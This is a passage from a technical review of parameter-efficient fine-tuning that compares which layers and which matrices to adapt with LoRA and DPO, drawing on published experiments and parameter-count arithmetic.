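Another experiment recorded the tuned model's activations while it processed either the preferred or the rejected answer, then patched them into the base model. Activations from preferred answers raised the margin, and those from rejected answers lowered it. This may reflect preference, but the activations also contain information about the words of each answer. The published controls used random noise and the base model's own unchanged activations, so they don't separate these explanations. Repeating the patch with the base model's activations for the same preferred and rejected answers would separate them.

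*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) includes a stronger control for location. The paper studies how models respond to cues that point to an answer, by swapping attention patterns between two checkpoints in each of the Tulu and OLMo families. Replacing the patterns in a middle band of layers transferred about 0.7 of the difference in behaviour in Tulu and 0.6 in OLMo. The control repeated the swap in 20 random sets of six layers outside the suspected circuit in each family, and every set transferred less than 0.3.

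Even in this experiment, the effect of a few layers depended on the rest of the model. Swapping three layers that the researchers call "readers" moved OLMo's behaviour about halfway towards the other checkpoint, but moved Tulu's in the opposite direction. Attention patterns also depend on the input from earlier layers, so the experiment shows where the computation differs but not which weight changes caused the difference.

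The layers involved can also vary with the prompt. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) measured how strongly MLP blocks push the residual stream towards refusal in six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. Post-training strengthened this push in all six pairs, whether the tuned models received their usual chat format or the same plain text as the base models. The push was concentrated in late layers with the chat format, but its distribution across layers depended on the format. A patching result from one prompt format may therefore not identify the right layers for another.

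The main tests differ in what they change and in how they can mislead:

| Test | Object changed | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation (Harada and colleagues) | None; compares finished runs | Link with accuracy gain peaks near depth 0.6 | Dataset and training method may affect both quantities |
| Block swap (Zhao and colleagues) | Weights of one block | Middle swaps do least harm; MMLU effects of 0.001–0.003 | Effects are tiny, and a harmless swap has several explanations |
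| Four-way swap (Zhou) | Weights before and after one cut | Late changes in instruction-tuned models work about three times as well with their own early layers | Scores single tokens and can't identify individual layers |
| Learned mask (ILA) | Strength of each matrix's change, then which matrices train | About 0.90 overlap between datasets; freezing the lowest quarter slightly raises most scores | Ranking depends on the starting score, and retraining allows compensation |
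| Activation patching (Chaudhury) | Activations at one layer | Strongest effect around layer 8 of 16 | One model pair; activations include the effects of earlier weight changes |

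## What happens when only some layers are trained

Late layers usually change most in supervised fine-tuning, but they are rarely the best choice when a developer can train only a few layers. In most published comparisons, training a block of middle layers worked better. Two papers on preference training recommend the first layers instead, though neither tested the middle layers. Training a well-chosen block sometimes works as well as training every layer. Few experiments hold the number of trainable parameters fixed, and there is little direct evidence that training fewer layers preserves more of a model's earlier abilities.

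### Setting up the comparison

Researchers make several copies of one checkpoint and train them on the same data. Each copy has trainable parameters in a different block of layers, and everything else stays frozen. The researchers then measure the behaviour they wanted to teach and the abilities the model already had.

Comparisons between training some layers and training all of them should use the same number of trainable parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B, rank-16 adapters on all seven weight matrices in each of eight layers have 10.5 million parameters. The same rank in all 32 layers gives 41.9 million, so the two runs differ in capacity as well as location. Rank 4 in all 32 layers also gives 10.5 million, so comparing it with the eight-layer run isolates location. In general, if k of L layers have rank r, the all-layer rank with the same parameter count is rk/L.

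As in ILA's freezing experiments, a block that succeeds on its own has enough capacity for the behaviour, but other layers might have learned the same correction. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Guiding Layer Placement in Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, express this with a quadratic approximation of the loss. If S is the set of trainable layers, g the gradient for their parameters and H the matrix of second derivatives, the largest possible reduction in loss is

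½ gᵀH⁻¹g

If H has no terms linking different layers, training several layers together achieves the sum of what each could achieve alone. If two layers correct the same error, training both achieves less than the sum. Xu and colleagues argue that when interactions between layers weaken with distance, spreading the trained layers across the network is safer than choosing adjacent ones.

### Supervised fine-tuning in segments

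Zhao and colleagues divided OLMo 2 models into five equal segments and placed LoRA adapters in one or more of them. They call the method Mid-Block Efficient Tuning. These are some of the accuracies on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics:

| Model | Trained segments | Accuracy | All-layer LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Last fifth | 0.135 | 0.19 |
| 7B | Second fifth | **0.375** | 0.28 |
| 13B | First fifth | 0.22 | 0.27 |
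| 13B | Second to fourth fifths | **0.30** | 0.27 |
| 32B | First fifth | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 32B | Second and third fifths | **0.32** | 0.29 |

The 9.5-point gain on the 7B model is large, but the gains on the two bigger models are only 3 points, and the paper gives no spread across seeds. On GSM8K's full test set of 1,319 questions, a score near 0.3 has a standard error of about 1.3 points. All the scores above are multiples of 0.005, which could be due to rounding or to using a sample of 200 questions. With a sample that small, the standard error would be about 3 points.

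There are 30 ways to train some but not all of five segments, and a different choice scored highest at each scale. The highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate how well that choice would do on new questions.

Zhao and colleagues tried to keep the number of trainable parameters nearly constant by using ranks 8 and 64. The counts still differ, since a fifth of the layers at rank 64 has 1.6 times as many parameters as all layers at rank 8. But on the 32B model, the block that outperformed the all-layer adapter had fewer parameters, so extra capacity can't explain that gain.

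A finer division of the 13B model gives a clearer picture of where the useful region ends. Zhao and colleagues trained one tenth of the layers at a time and measured accuracy on ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements:

| Tenth, from input to output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 45.0 | 45.9 | 46.9 | 47.6 | 47.7 | 47.5 | 45.0 | 42.2 | 39.7 | 38.2 |

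They conclude that layers between 20 and 80 percent of the depth form a plateau. In their figures, the plateau seems to end sooner, because the layers between 60 and 70 percent did no better than the first tenth, and those between 70 and 80 percent did worse. The drop towards the output is also much larger than the difference between early and middle layers.

The evidence on forgetting is thinner. Zhao and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, on two instruction datasets:

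| Trained segments, OLMo2-13B | IFEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.53 | 13.58 |
| All | 14.70 | 13.76 |
| First fifth | 14.61 | 13.63 |
| Last fifth | 14.65 | 13.72 |
| Third and fourth fifths | 14.54 | 13.60 |

All-layer training raised perplexity on IFEval by only 1.2 percent, so there was little forgetting to prevent. The middle block that stayed closest to the base model did not score best on GSM8K at this scale. Without that block's score on the task, we cannot tell whether it forgot less or just learned less. Perplexity on instruction data is also a weak substitute for testing facts, coding or reasoning.

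Xu and colleagues obtained much less favourable results for partial training. They trained five layers of each model, with the same adapter settings as in the all-layer run, so the five-layer runs had roughly a seventh of the parameters. Accuracies on four of their eight combinations of model and task were:

| Trained layers | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | Qwen3-8B, HellaSwag | LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | LLaMA2-7B, SVAMP |
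|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five early | 75.8 | 79.4 | 7.9 | 5.0 |
| Five middle | 70.0 | 70.6 | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| Five late | 61.3 | 74.3 | 8.0 | 10.7 |
| Five spread out | 68.4 | 79.1 | 8.6 | 8.7 |
| All | 70.4 | 89.3 | 20.2 | 39.3 |

Training all layers gave better results in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, where training five early layers did better. On LLaMA2-7B, no choice of five layers came close to matching all-layer training on the two arithmetic tasks shown here. A higher rank in those five layers might have narrowed the gap, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

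In Xu and colleagues' smaller experiments on GPT-2, which trained four layers at a time, a middle group scored best in four of six combinations of model and text-generation dataset, and evenly spaced layers scored best in the other two. They suggest that early layers have more error to correct but are harder to optimize, because their activations vary along fewer directions. On Qwen3-8B, training the early layers still worked best despite this difficulty.

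### DPO on the first or last layers

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, compared preference training at the two ends of the network. They applied SFT to base models using UltraChat conversations, then ran DPO on UltraFeedback preference pairs, training only one or three layers at the start or end of the network. They trained all the weights in those layers, without adapters. One layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 218 million weights, just under 3 percent of the model.

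AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use a judge model to compare answers with those of a reference model. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2 corrects for judges' tendency to prefer longer answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were:

| Layers trained with DPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 3.06 | 3.6 | 6.71 |
| Last one | 4.03 | 8.2 | 5.67 |
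| Last three | 4.05 | 10.4 | 6.32 |
| First one | 14.94 | 24.8 | 7.37 |
| First three | 16.38 | 25.3 | 7.40 |
| All | 20.16 | 26.2 | 7.47 |

Training only the first layer gave most of the benefit of training the whole model. Llama-3.2-3B also had a higher length-controlled score when only the first layer was trained (9.49) than when only the last was (3.52). *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by an overlapping team, repeats the 8B figures, so the two papers count as one experiment.

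A change in the last layer can only alter how the model turns finished features into token scores, which may explain much of the gap. But training the last layer also made the model do worse on MT-Bench than it did before DPO, which suggests another problem. The learning rate of 0.000005 may have been too high for those layers.

*Flexible Realignment* shows how much the learning rate can matter. With β at 0.005, full DPO on Qwen2.5-7B scored 26.94 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, but 6.09 at 5 × 10⁻⁶. With β at 0.01, training a single layer scored 17.53 at the lower rate and 20.66 at the higher one. Using the same learning rate for every choice of layers therefore doesn't make a comparison fair.

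The first-layer result led Zhu and colleagues to insert a new layer before the first. They copied the first layer and set the copy's two output matrices to zero, so that it initially passed its input through unchanged, then trained only that copy. After they tuned β and the learning rate, the model matched full DPO on Llama-3.1-8B, with a length-controlled score of 20.45. Adding two or three such layers gave lower scores than adding one, though these runs used the same settings as the single-layer run.

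Freezing every original layer did not reliably protect old skills. With the added layer, Llama's GSM8K accuracy rose from 57.0 to 60.7 percent and its MMLU score barely changed. Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K accuracy fell from 82.2 to 72.7 percent, and its MMLU score fell by 1 point. The paper doesn't report these tests for full DPO, so it doesn't show whether training one layer caused less forgetting than training them all.

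### Block-level DPO with a fixed budget

The 2026 revision of *Hierarchical Alignment*, by Chen, Dong and Zhang, is the best-controlled study of layer location. They applied DPO to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with 10,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. In each run, they trained rank-16 adapters on the four attention matrices of each layer in one block, which was 11 layers in Llama and nine in Qwen. They tested eight overlapping blocks per model, with three seeds per block.

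They also spread the same number of parameters over every layer, using ranks 5 and 6. The table gives DPO loss on held-out pairs. This loss starts at 0.6931 because the model is initially identical to its reference. Layer numbers start at 0.

| Trained layers | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| First block | 0.6699 | 0.6919 |
| Best block | 0.6559 (6–16) | 0.6753 (13–21) |
| Middle third | 0.6627 (11–21) | 0.6769 (10–18) |
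| Last block | 0.6817 | 0.6854 |
| All layers, same budget | 0.6684 | 0.6856 |
| All layers, rank 16 | 0.6546 | 0.6742 |

In both models, adapting only the middle third of the layers worked better than spreading the same number of parameters across all layers, and the 95 percent intervals for the differences exclude zero. Rank-16 adapters in every layer used about three times as many parameters and gave a slightly lower loss than the best block. Chen and colleagues chose their recommended block partly because it was close to the centre, and three seeds were too few to distinguish its results from those of the rank-16 run.

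At equal budget, the spread adapter lowered the loss by about as much as the average of adapters placed in the first, middle and last blocks. On Qwen, those three placements lowered it by 0.0012, 0.0162 and 0.0078, an average of 0.0084, compared with 0.0076 for the spread adapter. On Llama, the average was 0.022, compared with 0.025 for the spread adapter. Spreading the rank may therefore have hurt performance only because it moved some of the rank to less useful layers.

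The runs lasted only 625 updates, however, and even the best block on Qwen ranked only 62 percent of held-out pairs correctly. The losses may reflect how fast each layer learns more than how much it could eventually learn.

Lower loss did not always produce better answers. Two judge models, DeepSeek-v4-pro and GPT-5.5, compared Llama's answers on 1,000 prompts. The middle third had the lower loss, but both judges preferred the answers from the equal-budget spread, by 7.6 and 8.3 percentage points (the share of prompts won minus the share lost). On Qwen2.5-7B, both preferred the answers from the middle third, by 8.1 and 4.9 points, but the interval for the 4.9-point margin includes zero.

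The recommended block lost to rank-16 adapters in every layer by 6 to 8 points on Llama, with no clear difference on Qwen. Human raters also leaned towards the all-layer models, but not decisively. The raters were the three authors, who read Chinese translations of 120 pairs of answers for each model without knowing which version had produced which answer. All of the judging used models from one training seed, so the results don't account for variation between training runs.

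In another test, Chen and colleagues took the adapters trained in every layer and switched them off in one third of the network at a time. On Llama, switching off the adapters in the middle third raised the loss most, but lowered the answer-quality score from Qwen3-Max, another judge model, by only 0.03 on a five-point scale. Switching off those in the first third harmed the answers most, lowering the score by 0.45.

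### Safety training on reasoning models

Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured both target behaviour and retained ability, so their design is more informative about forgetting. Their rank-1 adapters had already made reasoning models nearly as safe as full fine-tuning did, with little loss of reasoning ability. They then varied the adapters' rank and which matrices and layers they adapted in a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-14B.

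Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained each configuration for 10 epochs and scored a checkpoint after every epoch for safety and for reasoning accuracy in mathematics, science and coding. They then compared each configuration's Pareto frontier, meaning the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beat on both safety and reasoning.

- **Rank:** with adapters on the whole MLP, rank 1 gave the best trade-off on AIME and close to the best on GPQA, a science test.
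- **Matrices:** adding attention adapters to the MLP ones made little difference. Within the MLP, adapting only the up projection did about as well as adapting all three matrices, and better on the two coding tests. Adapting only the gate or down projection did worse.
- **Layers:** with rank-1 adapters on the up projection, training layers 17–32 of 48 matched training every layer on AIME and GPQA and fell slightly behind on coding. Layers 5–20 and 25–40 gave a noticeably worse trade-off.

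The rank-1 adapter in the 16 middle layers has about 300,000 parameters, a third as many as the same adapter in every layer. The all-layer adapter can't match that size because its rank can't go below 1. Raising the middle-layer adapter to rank 3 would equalize the parameter counts and test whether its small shortfall on coding came from lower capacity.

The three blocks overlap, and half of the middle block is also in the late block. None includes the first four or last eight layers, so the experiment doesn't test the ends of the network. It also has no attention-only run. Choosing the best of ten checkpoints by their test scores can inflate every configuration's result by chance, especially on a test as small as AIME.

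Xue and Mirzasoleiman also tried to reduce interference with reasoning by editing a finished rank-4 update. They removed the parts that acted along the 64 strongest input and output directions of each original matrix. This reduced safety, so they enlarged the remaining update to compensate. The trade-off between safety and reasoning improved on AIME and GPQA, improved slightly on one coding test and worsened slightly on the other. Some of the damage to reasoning may therefore come from changes along directions the model already used heavily, but the effect was small and inconsistent.

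### Why some studies favour the first layers and others the middle

The findings conflict less than the recommendations do:

| Study | Training | Blocks compared | Best block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | SFT, LoRA | Fifths and combinations of fifths | Second fifth (7B); wider middle blocks (13B, 32B) |
| Xu and colleagues | SFT, LoRA | Five early, middle, late or spread-out layers | Varies by model and task |
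| Zhu and colleagues | DPO, all weights in the layer | First or last one or three layers | First |
| Chen and colleagues | DPO, attention LoRA | Eight blocks covering the whole depth | 6–16 of 32 (Llama); 13–21 of 28 (Qwen) |
| Xue and Mirzasoleiman | SFT on refusals, rank-1 LoRA | Three blocks, without the ends | 17–32 of 48 |

Zhu and colleagues tested only the two ends of the network. Chen and colleagues' results on Llama-3.1-8B agree with theirs, since training the first block of layers lowered the loss twice as much as training the last, but training a middle block lowered it more than either. Llama's best block is centred only about a third of the way up the network, so "early" and "middle" partly describe the same layers.

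The results for Qwen2.5-7B are harder to reconcile. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, training the first nine layers barely lowered the loss, and training the last nine worked better. Yet the single layer that Zhu and colleagues added at the bottom of the same model matched full DPO in their evaluations. That layer had 222 million trainable parameters, including an MLP, while the nine-layer adapter had 3.2 million and left the MLPs frozen.

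The two experiments also differed in their data, their learning rates and how strongly they held the model to the reference model (β was 0.1 for Chen and colleagues and 0.005 for the added layer). They measured success differently, which matters because the Llama results show that the best layers by loss can differ from the best layers by judged quality. A direct test would apply Zhu and colleagues' method to a single middle layer, tune its learning rate and grade its answers on the same benchmarks.

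Reinforcement learning may require a different choice of layers. When Li and colleagues froze the late layers of vision-language models during reinforcement learning, the gains disappeared. In *When Gradient Importance Lies*, reducing the rank from 32 to 20 in the layers with the smallest gradients lowered accuracy after GRPO but left the training reward unchanged. A layer could therefore be needed for reinforcement learning even if it seems dispensable during SFT or if reducing its rank doesn't change the training reward.

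### Choosing layers in practice

Training every layer is the safer default when memory allows, and ILA's results suggest that freezing a minority of matrices does little harm to performance. Restricting training to a block makes more sense when training or serving the adapter has to use few resources.

The savings in training time and memory depend on which layers are trained as well as on the parameter count, because the backward pass only has to reach the lowest trained layer. On Qwen3-8B, Xu and colleagues found that training five late layers was 55 to 75 percent faster than training all layers, while training five early layers was 32 to 45 percent faster. In Chen and colleagues' runs, the middle block used about 18 GiB less peak memory than the spread adapter with the same number of parameters, and each step took about 19 percent less time. Serving many unmerged adapters from one model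 also takes fewer resources when fewer layers are adapted.

For Llama-3.1-8B, a developer considering rank 16 in the middle 11 layers could compare it with these runs:

1. Rank 16 in all layers, to see what the restriction costs.
2. Ranks 5 and 6 alternating through all layers, to hold the budget fixed.
3. Rank 16 in the first 11 layers and, separately, in the last 11.
4. Rank 16 in 11 layers spread evenly over the network, to test whether a contiguous block matters.

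Each set-up needs its own learning-rate search, and the final comparison needs several seeds. Researchers should use a held-out set to choose the best block of layers and a separate set of prompts to judge the answers. Every set-up should adapt the same matrices within each layer, because adapting only attention can change the result as much as training a different block.

Checkpoints are easiest to compare for retained ability when they have learned the target behaviour equally well. If a model trained only in its middle block refuses 95 percent of harmful requests and a model trained in all layers refuses 99 percent, the first model's better mathematics score may only reflect less training. Researchers who save checkpoints throughout both runs can compare mathematics scores at the same refusal rate.

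## Which matrices to adapt, and whether that matters more than rank

Within a layer, adapters on the MLP matrices usually learn more than adapters on attention alone, even with the same number of parameters. Adapting every linear matrix is the safest choice, because it rarely does much worse than adapting only some of them. Whether the choice of matrices matters more than rank depends on the training data. On a small instruction dataset, rank-1 adapters on all matrices did slightly better than rank-256 adapters on attention. On a larger programming dataset, raising the rank from 16 to 256 added 14 percentage points to a coding score.

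### From attention to every linear layer

Hu and colleagues left MLP adapters to later work, but their GPT-3 experiments already suggested that adapting more matrices works better than raising the rank. They fixed the number of trainable parameters at about 18 million, which allowed rank 8 on one type of attention matrix in all 96 layers, rank 4 on two types or rank 2 on all four. On WikiSQL, a test of turning questions into database queries, adapting the query and key matrices gave 71.4 percent accuracy. Adapting the query and value matrices gave 73.7 percent, as did adapting all four types.

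They also varied the rank without holding the budget fixed. These are some of the WikiSQL accuracies, which vary by about 0.5 points between seeds:

| Adapted matrices | Rank 1 | Rank 8 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 68.8 | 70.4 | 70.0 |
| Query and value | 73.4 | 73.8 | 73.5 |
| All four attention matrices | 74.1 | 74.0 | 73.9 |

The rank-1 adapter on all four types has 9.4 million parameters, a sixteenth as many as the rank-64 adapter on the query matrices, yet it scored 4.1 points higher. It also matched full fine-tuning, which scored 73.8. Hu and colleagues warned that a low rank might not be enough for some tasks, such as one in a language absent from the pretraining data.

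In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) introduced a way to train adapters on top of a model stored in 4-bit precision. When they fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the Alpaca instruction dataset, adapters on only the query and value matrices did not match full fine-tuning, but adapters on all linear layers did. With adapters on all linear layers, ranks from 8 to 256 gave about the same results across three seeds per setting.

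That finding covers only adapters on all layers, so its usual summary, "rank doesn't matter", is too broad. It doesn't show whether a higher rank would help attention-only adapters. Dettmers and colleagues also describe the narrow set-up inconsistently. In the main text they refer to query and value matrices, but in the appendix's search settings they list key and query, the weaker pair in the GPT-3 experiments.

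They also kept α fixed while changing the rank. LoRA multiplies its update by α/r, so raising the rank from 8 to 256 made that multiplier 32 times smaller. They expected the learning-rate search to make up for this.

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) kept the multiplier constant instead, by setting α to twice the rank. They trained Llama-2-7B on about 110,000 programming questions and answers, with adapters on attention, on the MLP or on both, at ranks 16, 64 and 256. They tested the models on HumanEval, which has 164 tasks that involve writing short Python programs. Attention-only adapters did worst, and the MLP adapters accounted for most of the gain from adapting both.

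Rank mattered too. With adapters on all matrices, the HumanEval score after four epochs was 0.358 at rank 16, 0.417 at rank 64 and 0.498 at rank 256. Full fine-tuning peaked at 0.497.

An earlier version of the same paper, reposted on HackerNoon as *How Module Type and Rank Impact LoRA’s Effectiveness in Model Training*, described the effect of rank as subtle and recommended adapting all modules at a low rank such as 16. The final version recommends rank 256 if memory allows. Biderman and colleagues thank two readers for pointing out that high ranks need a larger α, which may explain the change. At rank 256, they found that α = 512 worked much better than 32 or 256 at every learning rate they tried.

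### The Thinking Machines experiments

In September 2025, John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines published the most detailed comparison of modules so far. They used Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and two main SFT datasets, Tulu 3 for instruction following and OpenThoughts3 for reasoning. They tuned the learning rate separately for each condition and compared SFT runs by loss, which is less noisy than benchmark scores but doesn't directly measure the quality of a model's answers.

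Attention-only adapters did clearly worse than MLP-only adapters on Llama-3.1-8B, and adding attention adapters to the MLP ones did not improve results. The same pattern appeared on a small subset of OpenThoughts3 and in reinforcement learning on MATH, a set of competition problems.

The reinforcement-learning method was similar to GRPO, with a reward for each correct answer. Schulman and colleagues chose Llama for the main runs because Qwen's pretraining data included material that improves mathematical performance, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds.

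Rank-1 adapters on all matrices matched full fine-tuning in these runs, so lack of capacity probably doesn't explain the poor results of attention-only adapters. Schulman and colleagues estimate that each answer supplies about one bit of information, because the only feedback is whether it was right. About 10,000 problems with 32 answers each would therefore supply about 320,000 bits. Even a rank-1 adapter on attention alone has about 850,000 parameters in Llama-3.1-8B.

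The MLP advantage also appeared in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its small MLPs ("experts") had its own adapter. Eight experts run for each token, so each adapter's rank was the total rank divided by eight. For example, a total rank of 256 means rank 32 per expert.

Schulman and colleagues say that this division keeps the ratio of adapter parameters to original weights the same in the experts as in other layers. With this model's shapes, however, the ratio at a total rank of 256 is about 6 percent for the experts and 24 percent for attention. Because there are so many experts, their adapters still have almost eight times as many parameters in total as the attention adapters. The adapters on the eight experts that run for a given token have only about half as many as the attention adapters. The result supports adapting the experts, but it doesn't separate the effect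 of where the adapters are placed from the effect of how many parameters they have.

### Matching the parameter count on Llama-3.1-8B

A comparison on Llama-3.1-8B separates the effect of which matrices are adapted from the effect of parameter count. Attention-only adapters at rank 256 did worse than MLP-only adapters at rank 128, although the two were nearly the same size (0.25 and 0.24 billion parameters, according to Thinking Machines).

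These totals follow from the matrix shapes. Over the 32 layers, each unit of rank adds 851,968 parameters for attention and 1,769,472 for the MLP. An adapter on the output matrix, which has 4,096 inputs and 128,256 outputs, would add 132,352 per unit of rank.

Multiplying by the rank gives the sizes below, in billions of parameters:

| Adapter | Layer matrices only | With the model's output matrix | Published |
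|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, rank 256 | 0.218 | 0.252 | 0.25 |
| MLP, rank 256 | 0.453 | 0.487 | 0.49 |
| Attention and MLP, rank 256 | 0.671 | 0.705 | 0.70 |
| MLP, rank 128 | 0.226 | 0.243 | 0.24 |

All four published figures match only if the model's output matrix also had an adapter. The settings page for Thinking Machines Lab's training service, *tinker.types.LoraConfig*, lists separate switches for attention, the MLP and the output matrix, so the service offers that option. If the experiments used that option, the label "attention-only" is not quite accurate, because 13 percent of that adapter's parameters were on the output matrix.

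The attention adapter has 3.5 percent more parameters than the MLP adapter if it includes the output matrix, and 3.7 percent fewer if it doesn't. Neither difference is large enough to be a likely reason the attention adapter performed worse.

### Why the MLP might learn faster

Schulman and colleagues suggest an explanation based on how similar the gradients of different training examples are, following earlier work by Malladi and colleagues. Let g_i be the gradient of the log-probability of token i with respect to the trainable weights. If one small step of size η trains the model on token j, the log-probability of token i changes by about

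η g_i · g_j

The table of these dot products for all pairs of tokens is the empirical neural tangent kernel. It describes how learning from one example affects the others early in training. Each dot product is a sum over the weight matrices:

g_i · g_j = Σ_m ⟨G_i,m, G_j,m⟩

Here G_i,m is the part of the gradient that belongs to matrix m. Larger matrices contribute more terms to the sum. If gradient entries were similar in size and agreed to a similar degree between examples in every matrix, the MLP would account for 81 percent of the sum within Llama's layers, the same as its share of the weights.

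An adapter can approximate its own matrix's contribution to the sum. At the start of training, B is zero and its gradient is (α/r)GAᵀ, where G is the gradient for the full matrix. Because A is random, multiplying by it roughly preserves the dot products between gradients, up to a constant factor, and a higher rank makes the approximation more accurate. But adapters on attention can reproduce only attention's share of the sum, however high their rank. This would explain why attention-only adapters still underperform when their rank is raised, and why MLP-only adapters learn almost as well as adapters on every matrix.

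The constant factor differs between matrices. Thinking Machines initialized A with smaller values for matrices with more inputs, which reduces the down projection's contribution by a factor of 3.5 relative to the others. With equal gradient entries, the MLP's share under LoRA would then be about 76 percent instead of 81 percent. The formula above describes plain gradient descent, so it doesn't account for Adam's rescaling of gradients.

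Matrix size alone also does not explain several results. GPT-3's four attention matrices all have the same dimensions, yet query and value adapters scored 2.3 points higher than query and key adapters with the same number of parameters. In the safety study by Xue and Mirzasoleiman, adapting only the up projection worked better than adapting only the gate or down projection, which are the same size.

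*The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for π0.5, a model that controls a robot from images and instructions. The model's "timestep modules" signal how far the network has progressed in generating an action. They hold far fewer weights than the attention and MLP matrices, and one training library omits them from its default target modules. At rank 32, adapters on these modules alone reached a success rate of 93.0 percent after 100 steps, compared with 91.4 percent for adapters on attention and the MLP. The 1.6-point gap is small given the likely sampling error. All the scores are multiples of 0.2, which would fit 500 trials per score and a standard error of about 1.2 points on each.

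The kernel argument is therefore more convincing as a claim about gradients than as a rule about size. A direct test would be to compute each matrix's share of the dot products before training, then check whether that share predicts how well the model learns with an adapter on that matrix alone. Matrices of equal size would make the best test cases.

### Replications and a counterexample

The closest replication is mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, a public code repository. It describes training Qwen3-4B for 200 steps on 6,400 examples from No Robots, with a separate learning-rate search for each set-up. The parameter counts below follow from the model's matrix shapes:

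| Set-up | Adapter parameters (millions) | Best learning rate | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All matrices, rank 1 | 2.1 | 0.00012 | 1.8489 |
| All matrices, rank 16 | 33 | 0.00022 | 1.8473 |
| All matrices, rank 256 | 528 | 0.00025 | 1.8457 |
| Attention only, rank 256 | 189 | 0.00035 | 1.8548 |
| MLP only, rank 256 | 340 | 0.00030 | 1.8491 |
| Full fine-tuning | – | 0.000025 | 1.8457 |

Rank-1 adapters on all matrices had a lower loss than rank-256 adapters on the attention matrices alone, with about 1/90 as many parameters. At rank 256, extending the adapters from attention to all matrices lowered the loss by 0.0091. Raising the rank from 1 to 256 on all matrices lowered it by only 0.0032.

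The differences are very small, with the gap of 0.0059 between the rank-1 and attention-only runs amounting to a 0.6 percent difference in perplexity. The test used only 100 examples, apparently the same ones used to choose the learning rate. mlsquare also warns that the training curves were highly variable and that different set-ups led at different steps. The order matches the one Schulman and colleagues found, but this experiment alone would be weak evidence for it.

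A test by the developers of PEFT, Hugging Face's adapter library, shows a larger effect with nearly equal parameter counts. PEFT's *Method comparison* sets the library's default query and value adapters against adapters on the three MLP matrices:

| Adapter | Parameters (millions) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Query and value, rank 32 | 9.2 | 48.2% |
| MLP, rank 8 | 7.6 | 50.3% |
| MLP, rank 10 | 9.5 | 51.3% |
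| MLP, rank 12 | 11.4 | 52.2% |
| MLP, rank 32 | 30.3 | 54.8% |

Moving the adapters from attention to the MLP, while keeping the number of parameters about the same, added 3.1 points. Raising the MLP rank from 10 to 32 added another 3.5, so in this test the choice of modules and the rank mattered about equally. The results come from preliminary runs on one developer's machine, with no repeats reported. The comparison also leaves out the key and attention-output matrices, so it doesn't show how well adapters on all the attention matrices would perform.

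Hugging Face has also published a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines results with TRL, its post-training library. In the guide's own experiment, rank-1 adapters on all linear layers of SmolLM3-3B matched full fine-tuning's reward during 500 steps of GRPO. mlsquare reports the same for Qwen3-1.7B after 50 steps. Both experiments support the claim that reinforcement learning needs only low-rank adapters, but neither compared attention-only with MLP-only adapters.

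*Is Attention Enough?* reports no advantage from adapting more matrices. Its experiment trained Qwen3-8B on about 25,000 solutions to mathematics problems, using rank 8 and three seeds. Attention-only adapters averaged 90.55 percent on GSM8K, while adapters on all seven matrices averaged 90.09 percent despite having 2.8 times as many parameters. The gap is inconclusive under the paper's threshold of one point, which was set in advance.

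The losses from this experiment suggest that attention adapters may learn more slowly at first and then catch up. In a preliminary run on 512 examples, the best validation loss was 0.356 with adapters on all matrices and 0.363 with adapters on attention only. After a full epoch on the main dataset, both reached 0.336. With further training, the loss rose more sharply with adapters on all matrices, a sign of overfitting. Schulman and colleagues also describe attention-only training as slower, so the two results are partly compatible. Without an MLP-only run, the experiment can't show whether the MLP would have been the better place for a small adapter.

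### Does attention add anything to MLP adapters?

Researchers disagree more about whether adding attention adapters to MLP adapters helps than they do about attention-only adapters. Schulman and colleagues found no further gain from adding them, but they read QLoRA's results as showing that adapting both works better than adapting the MLP alone. In the Qwen3-4B replication, adding attention adapters lowered the loss by 0.0034, which is too little to settle the question given the noise.

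Older comparisons mostly favour adapting both the attention and MLP layers. *Harnessing large-language models to generate private synthetic text* (2023), which used LoRA with privacy-preserving training, reports that adapting both was best in most cases, though MLP-only adapters were sometimes slightly better. *Learning to Modulate pre-trained Models in RL* (2023), a study of pretrained control agents, found that adapters on the MLP layers tended to matter more than those on attention, and that adapting both worked best. Neither comparison held the parameter count fixed, so some of the gain from adapting both may have come from having a larger adapter.

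Removing adapters after training tests which ones the trained model relies on, which is a separate question from which ones to train. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) describes a model that learned to reason through rank-1 adapters on both attention and the MLP. When the researchers removed all the attention adapters, scores fell but stayed above those of the base model. Removing all the MLP adapters lowered scores severely and left the model below the base on one of three tests.

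The trained model therefore depended on its attention adapters to some extent, but MLP adapters trained alone might have made up for their absence. This difference between removing adapters after training and training without them may also explain why results differ within the MLP. Removing adapters from the gate projection had the largest average effect on this model's outputs, whereas Xue and Mirzasoleiman got their best single-matrix results by training the up projection.

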